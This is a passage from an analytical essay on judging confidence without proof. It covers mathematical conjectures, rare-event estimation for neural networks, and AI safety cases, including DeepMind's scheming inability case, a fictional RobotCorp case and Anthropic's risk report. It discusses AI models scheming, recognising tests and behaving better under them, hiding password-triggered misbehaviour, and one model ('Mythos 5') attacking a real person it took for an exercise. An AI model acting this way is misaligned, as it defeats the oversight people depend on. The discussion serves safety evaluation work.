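| An outside auditor agreed | The auditor may have relied on the company's own tests |

Secure computers and close monitoring don't depend on the model's motives, so they are less likely to fail for the same reason. But they limit the model's opportunities without showing what it would do with one, and a capable enough model might get around them as well.

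People who defend the danger claim should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. The theorems about power-seeking and the argument from random desires both depend on how closely a trained model resembles an agent pursuing some goal of its own. If the resemblance is weak, both arguments are much weaker. A hundred experts persuaded by those arguments don't add a hundred independent pieces of evidence. The misconduct of Mythos 5 is better evidence in this respect because it was observed and doesn't rely on either argument, though it may show only determination to finish a task.

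People who agree about all the evidence may still disagree about what to believe if the argument fails. Suppose a company makes a case that the risk from its model is 1 in 100,000, and everyone agrees that there is a 1% chance that the case is flawed. An optimist who would put the risk at 1 in 1,000 without the case ends up at 2 in 100,000, while a pessimist who would put it at 1 in 2 ends up at about 1 in 200. Refining the company's estimate would barely change the pessimist's figure, but a second case that was just as reliable and failed for entirely different reasons would reduce it to about 6 in 100,000.

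## Confident beliefs in mathematics before the proof

Mathematicians often believe a conjecture for decades before anyone can prove it, and experts are nearly certain of some. Unlike most confident beliefs about advanced AI, conjectures are sometimes settled later, so they can be used to check how well people judge hard questions without a proof. In 2026 AI systems settled many famous conjectures, which added many more cases to check.

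### How people support a conjecture

The simplest evidence for an unproved conjecture is a list of checked cases. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, states that all the zeros of the zeta function (the inputs for which its value is 0) lie on one vertical line, apart from some that are easy to describe. The zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. Before anyone proved the hypothesis, people had checked more than 12 trillion zeros and found all of them on the line, according to ai-today.org's *Levent Alpöge’s AI-assisted Riemann proof claim* (2026).

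Mathematicians also treat the primes as if they were random, although nothing about them is. Around a large number *t*, about one number in ln *t* is prime. Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. If each number were prime with that probability, independently of the others, the probability that *t* and *t* + 2 are both prime would be about 1/(ln *t*)². Summing this over every *t* up to a million gives an expected total of about 6,250 pairs.

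But the chances that *t* and *t* + 2 are prime are not independent. If *t* is odd, so is *t* + 2, which doubles the estimate. Two unrelated numbers both avoid being multiples of 3 with probability 4/9, but *t* and *t* + 2 both do so with probability only 1/3, which multiplies the estimate by 3/4. In 1923, G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood made the corresponding correction for every prime. Together the corrections multiply the estimate by about 1.32, which gives about 8,250 pairs below one million. The true number is 8,169.

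A conjecture gains further support when somebody proves one of its consequences. If a conjecture H implies a statement E, then P(H|E) = P(H)/P(E). Someone with a credence of 0.6 in H and 0.75 in E should raise their credence in H to 0.8 on learning that E is true. If they were already 98% sure of E, their credence in H should rise only to about 0.61.

Finally, people try to refute the conjecture and fail. As with a failed search for alternatives to a theory, their failure is good evidence only if they would probably have succeeded had the conjecture been false.

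### The Mertens conjecture

The Möbius function *μ*(*n*) is 0 if *n* is divisible by a square larger than 1. Otherwise it is 1 if *n* has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Let *M*(*x*) be the sum of *μ*(*n*) for all *n* up to *x*. In 1897 Franz Mertens, who had a table up to 10,000, conjectured that *M*(*x*) is between −√*x* and √*x* for all *x* greater than 1.

By 1979 others had checked the conjecture up to 7.8 billion, and it didn't look close to failing. Beyond the first few hundred numbers, the size of *M*(*x*) never reached 0.6 × √*x* in that range. But in 1985 Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele proved the conjecture false. They wrote *M*(*x*)/√*x* as a sum of waves, one for each zero of the zeta function. The waves mostly cancel, but Odlyzko and te Riele showed that somewhere enough of them line up to push the ratio above 1.06. They didn't find an *x*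 where this happens, and a later search up to 10^16 didn't find one either.

The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a slightly weaker claim than the Mertens conjecture, that |*M*(*x*)| eventually stays below *x* to any fixed power greater than 1/2. So the same table seemed to support both conjectures, though the Mertens conjecture turned out to be false and the Riemann hypothesis is still unproven.

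Treating *μ* as random would have given the right answer to both. If its non-zero values were coin flips, the total would go past √*x* infinitely often but would eventually stay below any higher power of *x*. The details of this model are wrong, because real coin flips would almost certainly have broken Mertens's bound well before 10^16. But mathematicians also had a better reason to doubt the bound, because Albert Ingham had shown in 1942 that it must fail if, as most people expected, the frequencies of the waves are unrelated to one another. Billions of checked cases were weaker evidence than either argument, because every number that people could check was too small.

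### The case for P ≠ NP

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. One NP problem, 3-SAT, is to decide whether a set of true-or-false variables can be assigned values that satisfy every condition in a list. Each condition can be met in three ways, as in "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Checking an assignment is easy, but with *n* variables there are 2^*n* assignments to try.

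Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, meaning that some NP problems have no fast solution. In William Gasarch's three polls, the share of respondents who thought so was 61% in 2002, 83% in 2012 and 88% in 2019. Among respondents to the last poll who had thought hard about the problem, it was 99%. This agreement doesn't mean that the claim has a probability of 0.99, because the respondents chose to take part and the polls didn't record how sure they were.

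*3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on Gasarch and Lance Fortnow's blog Computational Complexity, gives two of the usual reasons for believing that problems like 3-SAT have no fast method. The first is that many people have looked for one and failed. The second, which the post presents as more convincing, is that a fast method for 3-SAT would give one for every problem in NP.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave a stronger argument in *The Scientific Case for P≠NP* (2014), which he wrote to rebut the view that the belief was only fashionable dogma. He compared the boundary between easy and hard problems to an invisible electric fence. Suppose we only want to satisfy as many 3-SAT conditions as possible. A random assignment breaks a condition only if all three of its parts come out wrong, which happens 1 time in 8. So 7/8 of the conditions hold on average, and a fast algorithm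 can guarantee that share. Johan Håstad proved that a fast algorithm that guaranteed any fixed amount more would make P equal to NP.

If P = NP, nothing special happens at 7/8, so it would be an odd coincidence that people looking for efficient algorithms reached exactly that threshold and got no further. The same thing has happened with many other problems, each with its own threshold, and an efficient algorithm that passed any one of these thresholds would have eliminated them all. A sceptic can still say that everyone was using the techniques of their time.

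That objection looks stronger after October 2026, when OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). Under ETH, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps, for some fixed *c* above 0. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm's running time grows more slowly than that, but still much faster than any fixed power of *n*. A month later, Cook reported a simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

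Learning that the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is false must count somewhat in favour of P = NP, because P = NP implies that ETH is false. How much it counts depends on what people believed before. In *Some Estimated Likelihoods for Computational Complexity* (2019), Ryan Williams, a leading complexity theorist, gave P ≠ NP 80% and ETH 70%. His 20% for P = NP was part of his 30% for ETH being false. If he had learned only that ETH is false, he should have moved to 0.2/0.3, or 67%, for P = NP. Someone who had given the two claims 99% and 90% should have moved to 10%.

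Those figures are probably too high, because people also learned how narrowly ETH failed. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. If P = NP, much better algorithms exist, and the AI's search might have found one. Still, the calculation behind those figures shows that nobody could reasonably have been 99% sure of P ≠ NP and indifferent to this news. Szeider's result also shows that experience with real 3-SAT problems was never evidence for ETH, for the same reason that Mertens's table was misleading.

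In November 2026 Anthropic proved Valiant's conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, which is some evidence for P ≠ NP. OpenAI released its own proof later the same day. The conjecture compares two sums that look almost alike, the determinant and the permanent of a square table of numbers. Computers can find the determinant with few additions and multiplications, and the proofs show that the permanent needs more than any fixed power of the table's size. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, writes that people have seen the conjecture as a "warmup" for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. But most experts already expected the conjecture to be true, so the proofs should raise their credence in P ≠ NP only a little. P versus NP itself was still open in late November.

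### What experts had expected

On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, announced a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Kai Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the result surprised nobody, because mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true. They had good reasons, including the checked zeros, the coin-flip argument and Pierre Deligne's proof of a close analogue in the 1970s. There were also partial results; in August, Anthropic reported that Claude had raised the share of zeros that provably lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%.

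Experts did much worse at predicting when the proof would come. Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Forecasters with strong track records gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of the year. Being right about whether a statement is true evidently didn't help people judge how hard it would be for AI to prove.

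The belief that multiplying two *n*-digit numbers takes at least about *n* log *n* steps turned out to be wrong. In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen found a method that takes slightly more than *n* log *n* steps, and proposed that *n* log *n* was the limit. David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven published a method that reaches this limit in 2021. In October 2026 OpenAI published one that takes about *n*(log *n*)^(1−*ε*) steps, where *ε* is 2^−182. In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, Harvey (2026) writes that *n* log *n* was "widely believed to be optimal", and that this result stood out because most of the others released with it had been expected to be true.

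No experiment could have shown that the belief was wrong, because even for numbers with 10^80 digits, about as many digits as there are atoms in the observable universe, the extra factor saves less than one part in 10^54. The belief rested mainly on fifty years of progress that seemed to be heading for *n* log *n*, and on the number of operations that the Fourier transform, the main tool in the fast methods, seemed to need. But the transform also turned out to need fewer operations, only about *n* times the square root of log *n* in one standard model of computation, according to Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*.

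People had made a similar mistake about the same problem before. For millennia, they thought the method taught in schools was the fastest way to multiply, until Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student, found a faster one in 1960 (Murtagh, 2026, *Mathematicians still don't know the fastest way to multiply numbers*). Multiplying two 1,024-digit numbers takes about a million single-digit multiplications with the school method and 59,049 with Karatsuba's.

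An OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture in May. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a suitable square grid the number is *n* to a power slightly above 1, and that power shrinks towards 1 as *n* grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better. The model found an infinite family of arrangements in which the power stays above 1 by a fixed amount. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, notes that the consensus among mathematicians had been wrong. Mathematicians had believed the conjecture mainly because nobody had found a better arrangement in 80 years, although the best proven limit, *n*^(4/3), left plenty of room for one. Within a week other researchers had adapted the technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved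 math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

Other results from the autumn confirmed some expectations and contradicted others. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) recorded what his colleagues had expected about several of these results, and Maier (2026) covers one more in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

| Claim | Earlier opinion | Outcome |
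|---|---|---|
| Random choices never save a program a substantial amount of memory (L = BPL) | Never in serious doubt | True |
| Unique Games Conjecture, about how hard it is to find approximate solutions | Divided | True |
| *n* × *n* tables of numbers can be multiplied in close to *n*² steps | A long-standing conjecture | False; the power is 9/4 |
| Some quantum operations stay hard even with the help of any ordinary lookup table | Most experts expected this | False |

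Several of the failed beliefs, including those about multiplication, unit distances, ETH and quantum operations, were claims that nothing better exists, and people held them largely because nobody had found anything better. P ≠ NP is also such a claim, though Håstad's theorem and others like it give it support that the multiplication bound never had. But VP ≠ VNP is such a claim too, and it was true. We can't tell from a handful of famous examples how often such beliefs fail.

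### Why the solved problems are a biased sample

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) gives a larger count, ranking open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports 78 counterexamples among 372 problems for OpenAI's large October release, a similar share of 21%.

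It is tempting to conclude that about a fifth of conjectures are false. But OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to its model, so more than 90% of them are missing from the count, and true and false conjectures may not be equally easy to settle. Suppose, to keep things simple, that every problem was a conjecture that is either true or false. Here are two ways to get the same 78 refutations and 294 proofs:

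| False conjectures among the 4,000 | Share of false ones refuted | Share of true ones proved |
|---|---|---|
| 130 (about 3%) | 60% | 7.6% |
| 1,200 (30%) | 6.5% | 10.5% |

The record isn't enough to distinguish between these. We would also need to know how OpenAI selected the problems and how often its attempts failed, and in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Henry Wilton complains that OpenAI hadn't shared either.

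Older data have a similar problem. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* found that notable conjectures had a 50% chance of being resolved within about 100 years, but warned that its list contained only conjectures that people still remembered. At that rate, about one problem in 300 would be resolved in six months, compared with djbinder's 32 in 100.

A counterexample also doesn't always mean that experts were wrong. When the Eilenberg–Ganea conjecture in topology turned out to be false, Xiaolei Wu, another mathematician who sent in a reaction, found it "not so surprising". The faster multiplication method did overturn a common belief, though it wasn't a counterexample in the usual sense. A well-calibrated person who gives many claims a 90% probability is right on roughly nine in ten of them, so to measure experts' calibration we would need the probabilities they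 gave beforehand.

Few mathematicians write such numbers down, which makes Ryan Williams's list valuable. He gave 70% to ETH, 25% to a stronger version of it, and 5% to the claim that a certain kind of randomness helps programs that have very little memory. All three are now known to be false. His probabilities add up to 1, so he should have expected about one of the three to be true. Because the miss is small and the stronger version of ETH implies the weaker one, the result is almost no evidence of how good his judgement is.

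### Presuming independence

The twin-prime estimate is what the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, calls a heuristic argument, meaning a reasoned estimate that rests on an unproved default assumption. Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu tried to make such arguments exact in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022). They assume by default that the average of *XY* equals the average of *X* times the average of *Y*, until somebody points out a connection between the two. Hardy and Littlewood's corrections account for connections of this kind.

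ARC hopes to apply the idea to neural networks. Suppose a network misbehaves only when two of its internal signals are both high, and each is high on 1 input in 1,000. The default estimate is that it misbehaves on 1 input in a million. If someone inspects the network's weights and finds that both signals are high whenever a particular word appears, and that word occurs in 1 input in 2,000, the estimate must rise at least 500-fold. Neither estimate requires observing the network misbehave.

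Christiano and his colleagues wanted an algorithm that gives the best estimate of any formally defined quantity from a list of such observations. They described properties it should have but didn't find an algorithm with all of them. Selective evidence is a particular difficulty, since someone can make a dangerous network look safe by mentioning only the connections that lower an estimate.

The approach also assumes that striking patterns have reasons that people could write down and check. Neyman turned this into a precise conjecture in *A Computational No-Coincidence Principle* (2025). The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, such as one that turns each 30-bit string into another. About a million inputs end in ten zeros, and if the circuit behaves randomly, each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros. We would expect about 1,000 such cases. If there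 are none, the circuit presumably has some structure that prevents them. The conjecture, stated for strings of any length, is that some fast checker can confirm a short explanation for every circuit with this property, but rejects every explanation for 99% of random circuits. If the conjecture is false, some networks might behave in extremely unlikely ways for no reason that anyone could check.

### Comparisons with sampling

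Sampling, which means running a model many times and counting how often a behaviour occurs, can't measure very rare behaviour. By the 3/*n* rule, even 65,536 runs without a failure support an upper bound on the failure rate no lower than about 1 in 22,000.

Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared estimation methods in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They used small language models with one, two or four layers and chose output words whose probabilities, measured with about 4 billion runs, were between about 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. They then tested how well each method estimated these probabilities when limited to about 65,536 runs.

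One approach, importance sampling, picks inputs that make the rare word more likely, then corrects for how much it favoured them. Another extrapolates from the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs. One version of this splits the activity into two parts and assumes they are independent, so each first part can be combined with every second part. This turns 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones.

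Importance sampling and the independence method both beat ordinary sampling, but importance sampling was more accurate. Its weakness for safety purposes is that it has to find inputs that make the behaviour more likely. If a model misbehaves only when given a secret password, other inputs may not make misbehaviour any more likely, and the search would then have nothing to guide it.

ARC has since narrowed its aim. In a November 2025 progress update, Neyman described the goal as matching the accuracy of sampling with the same amount of computation, by analysing a network's structure instead of running it on examples. *Estimating the Expected Output of Wide Random MLPs More Efficiently than Sampling* (2026) reports that ARC's researchers have exceeded this goal for one class of simple networks. Their method tracks how the distribution of signals changes from layer to layer, and for wide enough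 networks it needs much less computation than sampling to reach the same accuracy. It did particularly well on rare events.

But those networks have random weights, so they haven't learned anything, and presuming independence is easiest to justify there. Training creates connections between signals, and these are hard to find even in tiny networks. In January 2026 ARC published AlgZoo, a collection of small trained networks, as a challenge to other researchers. One picks out the second-largest of ten numbers and has only 432 parameters, compared with many billions in the largest language models. ARC couldn't yet explain it well enough to match sampling.

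### How far the comparison with AI safety goes

Mathematicians can have good reason to be confident in a claim before it is proved. Many believe the Riemann hypothesis, which is still unproved, because several different kinds of evidence support it. But a perfect test record can mislead. Mertens's conjectured bound held in every case anyone could check, yet it was proved false in 1985. An AI model that passes every test may likewise have been tested only in situations that were not demanding enough to make it fail.

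The comparison is too favourable to AI safety in other ways. The Riemann hypothesis has an exact statement, whereas people still disagree about what counts as trying to disempower someone. When a conjecture turns out to be false, mathematicians usually lose some theorems that relied on it, but they can find the mistake and carry on, which may not be possible after a mistake about advanced AI. Calculating the zeros of the zeta function also doesn't change where they lie, whereas a model that recognises a test may behave better because of it.

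This last difference is also a problem for the presumption of independence. Suppose a model would try to take power only if it saw five separate signs that the opportunity was real, and each sign appears in 1 test in 10. Treating the signs as independent gives an estimate of 1 attempt in 100,000 tests. That might be about right for the tests, but a real opportunity would show all five signs at once.

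## Safety cases and the confidence they can carry

A company deciding whether to release a model usually has many kinds of evidence, such as test results, studies of the model's internals, the record of earlier models and the opinions of its staff. A safety case combines this evidence into a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Aircraft and car makers also write them. Since 2024, UK AISI has published outlines of safety cases for advanced AI, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety policies.

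### Claims, warrants, evidence and defeaters

A safety case starts with a top claim about the system and breaks it into subclaims until the lowest-level claims are narrow enough to support directly with evidence. Every step also needs a warrant, a statement of why the subclaims or evidence are enough to establish the claim above them.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, describe a hypothetical developer who claims that it would need at most seven days to detect a new type of cyberattack and take its AI system offline. Three subclaims cover monitoring for attacks, revising the safety case and carrying out an emergency shutdown. The warrant, which links these subclaims to the main claim, is that the activities follow one another without delay. If staff waited a week between two of them, the seven-day claim could be false even though all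 three subclaims were true.

Some steps replace an unmeasurable claim with a measurable one. In the same example, the developer wants to show that a new type of AI-assisted attack would do no more than $1 billion of damage in those seven days. It supports this by claiming that no earlier type of attack, when new, did more than that in the week after its detection. For the warrant, the developer has to explain why AI-assisted attacks would be no worse than earlier ones, which is the part most people would doubt.

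A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of a safety case. Suppose the case claims that a model is safe, and the evidence is that it behaved well in 30,000 trials. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a report that the model misbehaved elsewhere. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as missing logs. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. For example, even if the logs are perfect, the model may have detected that it was being tested.

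Here is part of a safety case for the safety claim:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | For the next three months, this version of the model will not try to disempower people when it has a real opportunity |
| Subclaim A | It will not try if it believes that the opportunity is part of a test |
| Subclaim B | It will not try if it does not believe that |
| Warrant for the split | Every real opportunity falls under A or B |
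| Evidence for A | No attempts in 30,000 trials that the model described as tests |
| Warrant for A | The trials resemble real opportunities in every other way that matters |
| Evidence for B | No attempts in 500 trials in which the model's written reasoning never mentioned a test |
| Warrant for B | The model did not believe that those 500 trials were tests, and they resemble real opportunities |
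| Defeater for B | The model may have suspected a test without writing it down |

The split into subclaims is beyond doubt. Subclaim A is needed because Mythos 5 attacked a real person it had mistaken for part of an exercise. Most of the doubt concerns subclaim B, because researchers can't be sure what a model believes. Even if they could, 500 trials without a failure would only support an upper bound of about 1 in 170 on the failure rate.

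### Deductive steps and inductive steps

People who write safety cases disagree about what kind of reasoning should connect the parts. In a deductive step, the conclusion must be true if the premises are, whereas an inductive step only makes its conclusion more probable. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby argue in *Assurance 2.0* (2020) that the steps should be deductive, with inductive ones used only "if absolutely necessary". *Modus ponens* and the rule that infers "A and B" from A and B separately are enough for most purposes.

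The remaining doubt is about the evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby want people to judge evidence by both how probable it makes a claim and how much it changes that probability. One measure of the change is P(C|E) − P(C), the claim's probability given the evidence minus its probability beforehand. If a developer was 95% sure its model was safe before testing and 96% sure afterwards, its final confidence is high, but the tests added only one percentage point. When the evidence is weighty enough, whoever writes the safety case treats the claim as true and continues with the deductive steps. They must also search for defeaters and answer them until no credible doubt remains that could change the decision.

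In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also accept inductive, statistical and analogical reasoning, as well as arguments to the best available explanation. They point out that engineers build aircraft to precise specifications and understand how the parts behave, whereas AI developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. There is often no agreed right answer to test a system against, so the developer can claim only that the system does no worse than the people or software it replaces, and that claim depends on statistics and comparison.

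The disagreement over whether safety arguments should be deductive or inductive matters less than it seems, because an author can make any inductive step deductive by adding its warrant as a premise. The doubt about the step then becomes an equally large doubt about the premise. In a deductive argument, small doubts can add up unnoticed if the author treats every well-supported claim as true, as in the preface paradox. Assurance 2.0 therefore also requires an assessment of the remaining doubts.

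In *Formal Assurance Arguments* (2015), the safety researcher Patrick Graydon questioned the more ambitious idea of writing such arguments in formal logic. He argued that it was unclear whether formalising an argument improves it, or whether any improvement outweighs the drawbacks. One possible drawback is that fewer people can check the argument. An engineer who knows how a machine fails might spot a false premise in plain English but be unable to read the symbols. Assurance 2.0 avoids part of this problem by keeping its claims in ordinary language.

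### Putting a number on a safety case

Someone deciding whether to release a model will want to know how confident to be in the safety case for it. Barrett and colleagues distinguish this confidence from any probability stated in the claim. A developer can often gain confidence by claiming less. For example, "the chance of a billion-dollar loss is at most 1%" is easier to support than "there is no risk".

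"Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases" examines part of a safety case outline about cyber misuse, whose top claim is that deploying the system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". To estimate probabilities for the lowest-level claims, it proposes a version of the Delphi method, which collects expert estimates over several rounds, using language models in place of human experts. Other people can repeat the process and read the models' reasoning. But the models may have learned the same mistakes from similar training data, so their agreement is weak evidence that an estimate is right.

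Barrett and colleagues then combined probabilities in two ways: by adding up the doubts, as in Adams's bound, and by multiplying the probabilities. The part they studied had only seven components. To be 95% confident in its conclusion, they needed to be about 99.3% confident in each one:

7 × 0.007 = 0.049 and 0.993^7 ≈ 0.952

By the same arithmetic, a case with 100 essential components would need about 99.95% for each. Barrett and colleagues expect even 99.3% to be very hard to achieve, especially for claims about the future. They add that their components were all essential and that a case with several different arguments for the same claim might do better.

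Some researchers also doubt the methods themselves. Graydon and his colleague Michael Holloway found that people who proposed ways of quantifying confidence usually illustrated them with examples instead of testing them, and that some of the methods could give implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby think their own method avoids this, because it is conservative and they apply it only to cases that are already valid and sound. But even they say the final number means little by itself and is mainly useful for comparing versions of a case or finding its weak points. Barrett and colleagues also cite interviews with 19 practitioners, 13 of whom viewed quantitative methods negatively and one positively.

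*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a simpler measure, which counts the defeaters found and resolved. If the author has found ten and resolved nine, the score is 9|10. This isn't a probability, since the one remaining defeater could invalidate the whole case. A careless team that found only two defeaters and resolved both would also appear to have done better than a careful team that found ten and resolved nine.

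### DeepMind's case and its reviewers

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model couldn't do severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend. DeepMind claimed that a scheming model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and have at least a basic awareness of its own situation. It then used test results to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities. This is an inability argument, so it doesn't depend on the model's goals.

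*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports a review that took about four person-months. The reviewers praised DeepMind for presenting its argument clearly and publishing its evaluations, but they doubted the premise about stealth. They cite a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which only had to get past ordinary checks before it crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024 and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. Their other example, a software error at the trading company Knight Capital, is weaker because it cost about $460 million, less than their own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. Both were accidents, but a model with permission to change important software might do similar damage deliberately with one ordinary-looking change.

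The reviewers thought the test results moderately supported the claim that Gemini did badly on DeepMind's stealth tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the stealth to do harm in real use. They decided not to publish likelihood ratios because the numbers would have been highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. DeepMind had listed some defeaters itself and said the case would hold for the near future anyway, but it did not say how large the remaining risk was or why it was acceptable.

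Reviewers of DeepMind's safety case judged it by the standards for a release decision, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or written it only as research. If it was only research, the missing engineering documents they complained about matter less, but the premise about stealth is still doubtful.

### A claimed risk below 1 in 10,000

In August 2026 some of the same researchers reported on their own trial safety case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). The case is about a fictional company, RobotCorp, that wants to use an AI coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write software for its robots, which work alongside people. The top claim is that the probability of the agent causing unacceptable harm over the next three months is less than 1 in 10,000. Unacceptable harm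 means a loss above $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty, counted over the lifetime of the products that contain the agent's code.

The case divides this allowance between three sources of harm:

| Source of harm | Maximum probability | State of the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Human malice | 1 in 20,000 | Left to a separate safety case |
| Mistakes, without malice or scheming | 1 in 40,000 | Left to a separate safety case |
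| Scheming by the agent | 1 in 40,000 | Partly developed |

These probabilities add up to 1 in 10,000, so the top claim follows if each limit holds and the three sources cover every kind of harm. The case then divides scheming into harm through the robots' software and harm through the company's own systems. It allocates the full 1 in 40,000 to the software, which leaves nothing for the company's systems. The researchers say they have not yet set these allocations.

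Three subclaims support the limit for the software: the agent lacks the ability to scheme, physical limits on the robots would prevent harm, and RobotCorp would catch harmful code before using it. The claim about ability comes from DeepMind's case, and the researchers expect to drop it. For the claim about catching code, they list the evidence RobotCorp would need, including the share of deliberately planted faults that its checks catch and a measure of whether different checking tools miss the same faults. They gathered none of this evidence because RobotCorp is imaginary.

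They also list 18 defeaters, 17 of which are still open. The other concerned an assumption they had already withdrawn. One open defeater is that the case neither derives the 1 in 10,000 figure nor assesses confidence in it. Another is that using the agent may change employees' behaviour in unforeseeable ways, which the researchers think no further evidence could resolve. The agent could also write some of the software tests that RobotCorp then uses as evidence about the agent.

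The missing confidence assessment matters a great deal. Suppose RobotCorp was 95% confident in its top claim, and the probability of unacceptable harm would be 1 in 100 if the claim was false. The overall probability of harm could then be as high as

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0006

or about six times the limit. The researchers acknowledge that their case doesn't show that the agent is safe to deploy. They wrote it to find out whether somebody could make such a case after more work.

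### Cases that confirm a decision

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers have borrowed the idea of a safety case but neglected much of what safety engineers know about writing one. In aerospace, engineers start the case early in development and keep revising it until the system goes out of use. It records how they identified hazards and reduced the risks. They consider an aircraft safe because of this work, and its test flights are only part of the evidence. AI researchers usually write the case after the model exists, and argue that the model is safe because testers found nothing wrong.

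A safety case that starts this late can easily become a way to justify a decision the company has already made. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety". In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people responsible for its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They treated the case as paperwork and missed the most important dangers.

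One answer to Feakins and colleagues is that AI is too new for the old methods. Lee and colleagues argue that traditional safety cases depend on predictable parts and known ways of failing. AI models may show new abilities after release, and a company that builds a product on another company's model may not control when that model changes. So developers can't simply copy an aircraft safety case, but they could still record their training decisions and start by asking how harm might happen.

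The RobotCorp exercise suggests that older methods can help find gaps in a safety case. When the researchers compared theirs with British guidance on employees who harm their own organisations, they found they had left out risks such as the agent influencing staff or giving a malicious outsider access to company systems.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objects for a different reason: writing safety cases could have bad effects on how people think. He would prefer developers to concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. Greenblatt's worry still seems reasonable, because staff who have to argue that a model is safe have a motive to choose favourable evidence. But someone must eventually decide what the evidence implies, and writing the argument down makes it easier to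 check.

Outside critics can make up for some of this bias. DeepMind's reviewers tried to show that the system was unsafe, and wrote three "counter-cases" against important parts of the argument. The RobotCorp researchers designed a test of whether the person making the decision finds an error planted in the safety case, but they haven't tried it out yet.

Safety cases can also change decisions. RobotCorp's imaginary chief executive wanted to deploy the agent for general use. When the researchers couldn't support that, they limited the proposed deployment to the team that writes product software, and then changed the question to whether the company should fund more safety work. A company under commercial pressure could abuse the same process by narrowing the claim until it was easy to defend, then using the model more widely than the claim covered.

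### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is a recent example from a leading developer and rates the risk from "misalignment in high-stakes settings" as low. The company's first such assessment, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the rating was still "very low" in the report immediately before August's.

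Eight claims support the rating. In slightly simplified form, they are:

1. Models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly.
2. The expected harm from known misalignment is low.
3. Unknown severe misalignment that is pervasive, meaning that it isn't confined to particular contexts, is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from unknown severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts is low.
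5. Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment.
6. They are somewhat likely to prevent it from unknown pervasive misalignment.
7. The report's analysis of possible threats is sufficient.
8. The risk from misalignment that somebody deliberately builds in is low.

Claim 7 serves as a warrant for the others, because they can't establish that the overall risk is low if the report has missed an important threat. Claim 3 is the closest to the safety claim, and Anthropic gives four lines of evidence for it:

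| Line of evidence | How likely it makes unknown pervasive misalignment |
|---|---|
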